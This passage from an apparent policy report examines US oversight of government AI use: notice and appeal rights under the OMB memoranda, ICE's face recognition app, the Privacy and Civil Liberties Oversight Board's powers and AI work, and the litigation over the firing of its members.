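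The Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* illustrates the notice problem. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and the Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security, and some cases cannot continue without that evidence.

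A third obstacle is that the government can give a plaintiff what they asked for in the middle of a lawsuit, then argue that no dispute remains. If the court agrees, it never rules on the procedure. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in 2024 in *FBI v. Fikre*. It held unanimously that taking Yonas Fikre off the no-fly list did not end the case, because the government had not shown that it would not relist him for the same conduct.

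The commission accepted that the government has serious reasons for secrecy. If the government confirms to a real suspect that they are on a watchlist, the suspect may change phones, routes or associates. A detailed explanation might expose an informant, and publishing the factors in a risk model would help people evade it. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the revised no-fly procedure as applied to several plaintiffs, though the government had not given them all of its reasons.

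These arguments are better reasons for withholding some details than for disclosing nothing. An agency can often disclose that software contributed to a decision without revealing how the software works, and it can give an unclassified summary of its reasons. A judge can examine the rest in private. The commission did not work out these compromises, although they would have been an obvious subject for the Attorney General's guidance.

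### Notice and appeal in the federal AI rules

For civilian systems, the White House budget office went further than the commission. Its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to tell people when AI meaningfully influenced a negative decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, according to Washington Technology's *New White House policy mandates safeguards for federal AI use* (2024). Agencies also had to offer an appeal "where practicable" and a way to choose a human alternative. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* adds that a person who appealed was to get timely human review and, if appropriate, a remedy.

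The 2025 replacement, M-25-21, kept part of this. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists remedies or appeals among the minimum practices, and says agencies must pause or stop high-impact AI that does not comply. But the budget office appears to have dropped the separate duty to notify people of adverse decisions and the right to choose a human alternative. The loss of notice is significant because people cannot appeal an AI error if they do not know AI was involved.

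Human review is useful only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned a House committee about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer even when other evidence contradicts it (*Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, 2024). Laperruque noted that the FBI and many police forces set face recognition software to return candidates no matter how poor the match. An untrained reviewer may mistake the best of several poor matches for a credible lead.

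Both memoranda exempt national security systems, so these rights do not apply where secrecy is greatest. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2024) acknowledged that some commenters on its draft of M-24-10 thought the definition of those systems too broad, but it kept the exemption. The separate national security framework of October 2024 provided for notice and human review when AI contributed to adverse employment decisions about federal personnel, but it apparently included no similar duty toward the public.

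### Whether the reviews and guidance appeared

It is unclear whether DHS and the FBI ever carried out the reviews the commission wanted. In December 2023 Patel called redress at such agencies "already very weak" and asked Congress to require them to review their procedures and have the Attorney General approve the results. Patel would have had little reason to ask if the agencies had already published thorough reviews, though they could have done some work internally.

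The Attorney General's guidance is equally hard to trace. According to FedScoop, the Justice Department had an interim policy on face recognition by 2024 and gave it to the US Commission on Civil Rights. In December 2024 the department published a report on AI in criminal justice, as President Biden's AI order required. Neither document is the guidance on AI and due process that NSCAI proposed for intelligence, border and police agencies, though both cover related subjects.

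In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets officers photograph a person's face and search government databases. In January 2026 the technology news outlet 404 Media reported on testimony in an Oregon court case about a woman whom immigration agents had detained. Agents scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

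People cannot decline the scan, according to a DHS document that 404 Media published earlier. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that officers could treat a match as "definitive" and disregard a birth certificate. If officers follow that policy, a citizen cannot count on correcting a mistaken match on the spot.

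The remaining options are slow. DHS TRIP is for travelers, not people stopped on the street. A detainee can ask a federal judge for release, and in deportation proceedings the government has to prove that the person is not a citizen. Someone wrongly held can later file a claim for damages or complain to the DHS civil rights office. Most of these steps are difficult without a lawyer, and a person released after an hour may never learn which name the app returned.

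## Oversight by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and inside agencies

Many AI errors will not show up in individual complaints, so someone with access to the systems has to look for them. For classified systems, that person also needs a security clearance. NSCAI wanted to strengthen the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews agencies from outside, and the privacy and civil rights officials who work inside them.

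### How the Board works

The Board began as a proposal of the 9/11 Commission. In 2004 the commission recommended that agencies share more information and that the government tighten identification and border checks. It also found that no office was responsible for checking across the government whether officials were protecting liberty while carrying out such measures. According to the Board's *History and Mission*, Congress first placed the Board inside the Executive Office of the President, then made it an independent agency within the executive branch in 2007.

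The President appoints the Board's five members to staggered six-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. At most three can belong to the same party, and only the chair works full-time. The Board needs three members for a quorum, as EPIC (2025) noted when the Board lost its quorum.

The Board may read all relevant executive agency records, including classified ones, and interview any executive branch employee. To get documents from a private company, such as a software vendor, it has to ask the Attorney General for a subpoena.

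The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs, advises on proposed laws and policies, and reports to Congress and the President twice a year. It cannot order an agency to change or stop a program, so its influence depends on persuading people who can, which it has sometimes done. In 2014 a majority of the Board recommended ending the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and Congress ended it the next year, though Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the program a public controversy.

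The remit is also narrow. In a 2024 Just Security article, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey wrote that it might not cover uses of AI such as monitoring racial justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments, or counterintelligence programs aimed at Chinese Americans.

### What NSCAI wanted to add

NSCAI wanted the Board to see AI systems before agencies fielded them, to examine them at a technical level, and to have the money and staff to do so. Seeing systems in advance would be a real change, because the Board could request documents only about systems it already knew existed, and an agency might have used a system for years by the time the Board finished its review.

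The Board's staff would need test results, and perhaps the model itself, to find out how often a system is wrong. Patel and Toomey wrote that in 2021 Congress considered a provision clarifying that the Board's access covers underlying data, training and testing processes, and models. They were still asking for such a provision three years later, so Congress evidently had not enacted it.

NSCAI does not seem to have proposed widening the Board's legal remit. Wiley Rein's summary, *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections*, describes the aim as better oversight of AI that agencies use for counterterrorism. EPIC omitted that qualification when it listed AI oversight by the Board among the report's key safeguards. The qualification matters because the Board could review the DHS screening tool in the earlier example if DHS used it to look for terrorists, but perhaps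 not if DHS used the same software to look for smugglers. NSCAI left AI used outside counterterrorism to its proposed task force.

John Davisson of EPIC supported strengthening the Board, according to Nextgov, and the Board's small staff and budget help explain why. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff and identified only one of them as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, while the DHS inspector general, who audits a single department, had $214.9 million. Patel and Toomey counted eight public reports on counterterrorism programs in the Board's history, plus four follow-up assessments. An office of that size could examine a few AI systems closely but could not review every system before launch.

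### The Board's work on AI

The Board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism and related national security programs on 11 July 2024. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was one of the speakers. *Full Statement of Miranda Bogen* (2024) addresses the privacy and civil liberties issues these uses raise. The Board does not appear to have published a general report on AI before it lost its quorum six months after the forum.

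The Board produced more on particular programs. In one project, listed in PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, it examined how Customs and Border Protection uses passenger name records, the booking data airlines hold on each traveler. The Board looked at how the agency matched these records against terrorism information, and at its analytic techniques, including data mining and any targeting based on patterns of behavior. These uses are quite similar to the hypothetical screening tool. The Board closed the project in July 2024 and said changes to the program had reduced the privacy risk to Americans. It seems to have announced this by letter, without a full public report, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much changed.

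The Board's staff also studied face recognition at airport checkpoints, and the error rates in the previous section come from that study. They described the risks, assessed how the Transportation Security Administration handled them and recommended improvements. They published the study in 2025, after the Board had lost its quorum.

### A dedicated authority for AI

Patel and Toomey argued that Congress should create an oversight authority for AI in national security systems, either by expanding PCLOB or by creating a new body modeled on it. They argued this soon after the White House budget office had exempted these systems from its rules on AI. In their view, officials inside an agency cannot provide enough oversight alone because leaders can sideline them and lawyers can interpret the safeguards so that they no longer apply.

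| | PCLOB under existing law | Patel and Toomey's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it covers | Efforts against terrorism | All AI in national security systems |
| Rights it protects | Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy, civil liberties and civil rights |
| How it learns of AI systems | Its own inquiries and agency privacy officers' reports | Notice from a senior official in each agency, for existing and proposed systems |
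| Members | One full-time, four part-time | All full-time, with computer science among the qualifications |
| Power over a system | Advice | Advice, including express authority to recommend that an agency stop using the system |

The authority would also have to seek declassification of its reports. Patel and Toomey included this duty because critics, including a Board member, had faulted PCLOB for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, a National Security Agency surveillance program.

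This plan would fix more than NSCAI's, especially on scope. The requirement for notice is probably its most useful part. But the authority could still only make recommendations, and an agency convinced that a system was valuable could keep using it. Patel and Toomey accepted that such a body would not replace notice and remedies for the people affected. They also took PCLOB's independence as their model, but within a year the President had removed most of the board's members.

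### The removal of three members

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and Travis LeBlanc, who had co-written the 2021 article supporting NSCAI's task force, were both Democratic members of the Board. President Trump had nominated them in 2018. On 21 January 2025, the day after he returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed them to say that they had to resign within two days or lose their positions. They did not resign, and the President fired them, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. He also fired the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the Board. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican. The firings left the Board without a quorum.

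LeBlanc and Felten sued on 24 February. Franklin did not join them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). On 21 May Judge Reggie Walton ruled the firings unlawful and ordered the government to treat both as members. He found that Congress had made the Board independent and had implicitly protected its members from removal without cause.

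The government appealed. On 1 July three judges of the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order while the appeal continued, and later that month the full court declined to reconsider. The judges had scheduled argument for 28 October, but in early October they took the case off the calendar to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

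That case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had fired from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court held that Congress cannot limit the President to removing FTC commissioners "for cause", such as neglect of duty. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

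The PCLOB appeal then resumed. On 13 November, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the D.C. Circuit to side with PCLOB. Four days later, Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that a panel of that court had considered removals at two obscure boards. Given the timing, PCLOB was probably one of them. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. If it had not, the July 2025 suspension was still in effect and neither man was back on PCLOB.

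### Whether Congress can protect an advisory board

The two sides disagree first about the 2007 law, which does not say that the President needs a reason to remove a member. The appeals judges suspended Walton's order, reasoning that the President can remove senior officers of this kind at will unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, and that here it had not. They added that forcing a President to work with officials he has removed interferes with his supervision of the executive branch. Twenty states and the Arizona Legislature backed the government.

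LeBlanc and Felten pointed out that an earlier version of the law said members served at the President's "pleasure", and that Congress deleted those words when it rebuilt the Board and gave members fixed terms, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). Eleven members of Congress made a similar argument in support, stressing that Congress had also expanded the Board's duties to Congress, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025).

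The deletion is good evidence that Congress wanted independence, but weaker evidence of a legal limit on removal, because it left the law without any provision on the subject, and judges usually interpret that as allowing removal. Fixed terms do not settle the matter either, since in 2023 the same appeals court held that President Biden could remove Roger Severino from the council of another advisory body, the Administrative Conference of the United States, before his term ended.

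LeBlanc and Felten also made the practical argument in their *Complaint* (2025) that members could not give Congress candid advice if they could lose their positions for criticizing the executive branch. This is a persuasive reason to protect the Board, but a court still has to find the protection in the statute.

If the judges find it there, they must then decide whether the Constitution allows it, and *Slaughter* makes that argument harder for the fired members to win. The Supreme Court reasoned that officials who exercise the President's power must answer to him. The fired members' best reply is that the Board exercises very little of that power. The FTC can sue companies and issue rules, whereas PCLOB investigates and advises. When the D.C. Circuit upheld removals at two labor boards in December 2025, it relied on the executive power those boards exercise, according to Bloomberg Law's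 *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025).

Chief Justice John Roberts left some room for this reply in *Slaughter*. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist those agencies upon the President", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. PCLOB is hard to classify this way because it reports to Congress but also advises the President and belongs to the executive branch. Roberts also accepted that some offices carry no executive power, though his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

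The government therefore looks more likely to win, mainly because it needs to win only one of the two arguments. Congress could respond by moving the Board into the legislative branch, alongside GAO. That would strengthen the Board's claim to independence, but intelligence agencies have long resisted giving GAO the kind of access the Board has.

Even a victory for LeBlanc and Felten would not restore the quorum unless the Senate confirmed another member. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the law let him stay for at most one more year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would be only two members, one short of a quorum.

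### What one member and a staff can do

Without a quorum, the Board cannot vote to adopt staff conclusions as its own recommendations. But the staff can still investigate and publish under their own name, and they did so several times in 2026.

One PCLOB staff report covered Section 702, a surveillance law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and can search for them later. The staff issued the report before an April 2026 deadline for Congress to renew the law. They concluded that Section 702 remained among the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats and that reforms since 2023 were helping privacy, but that the FBI could further improve its systems. Williams published an article urging Congress to renew the law.

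In 2023, by contrast, the full Board had split over Section 702. The three Democrats wanted a court to review searches for Americans' communications, while Williams and the other Republican disagreed. The staff may well be right that the later reforms worked, but Congress no longer had a dissenting member's view to compare with the staff's.

The staff were more critical of the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, they credited the bureau's effort but found that the process lacked rigor and clarity and had little effect on where resources went. They sent the classified report to agencies and congressional committees and published a summary. Evidently the staff can still obtain secret material and criticize an agency that holds it.

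Their choice of subjects is harder to interpret. They reported on earlier government efforts against disinformation on social media, and in December 2025 PCLOB held a forum on "debanking", or banks closing customers' accounts. Both are legitimate civil liberties questions, but the Trump administration also complained about both. None of the 2026 reports appears to be mainly about AI, though an earlier staff report described the tools the FBI uses to search publicly available information and the privacy rules for using them.

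### Oversight inside the agencies

NSCAI also wanted DHS's Privacy Office and its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties to have a stronger role in buying and approving AI. Congress had provided for both functions when it created the department in 2002. The Privacy Office reviews privacy impact assessments, and the civil rights office advises on policy and investigates complaints.

Involving both offices at the buying stage makes sense because DHS has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract. It can then require the vendor to provide error rates for different groups or to let auditors inspect the model. If DHS asks two years later, the vendor may refuse or charge extra. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 partly followed this idea by giving both offices a role in writing the department's AI policies. That role falls short of the power to approve each system, however,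 and DHS agencies had already bypassed an existing requirement when they bought phone location data without privacy assessments.

Privacy and civil liberties officers at eight agencies must also send the Board regular reports on their reviews, their advice and the complaints they receive. A cut to an internal office can therefore reduce the information the Board receives.

In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of its civil rights office. A department spokeswoman said the office and two others had obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles. Advocacy groups sued the next month, and the department told the court it would keep performing the functions the law requires. It is unclear how many people worked in the office by December 2026, or whether any of them reviewed AI systems. Shortly after the cuts, Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using its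 face recognition app on the street. NSCAI had wanted the office to examine this kind of tool.

NSCAI's remaining proposal was a standing body to coordinate auditors of AI. Each inspector general covers one department or agency, but an AI system can span several. If Customs and Border Protection used a commercial model to screen travelers against FBI records, the DHS inspector general could examine the screening and the Justice Department's could examine the records. Neither would automatically see the whole system. The body could have arranged joint audits and shared technical expertise with smaller offices.

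No such body for AI appears to exist. Inspectors general have had a general council since 2008, and GAO's 2021 accountability framework partly meets the need by giving auditors a common list of practices to check. But inspectors general's jobs became less secure in January 2025, when President Trump fired those at numerous agencies in the same week that he told LeBlanc and Felten to resign.
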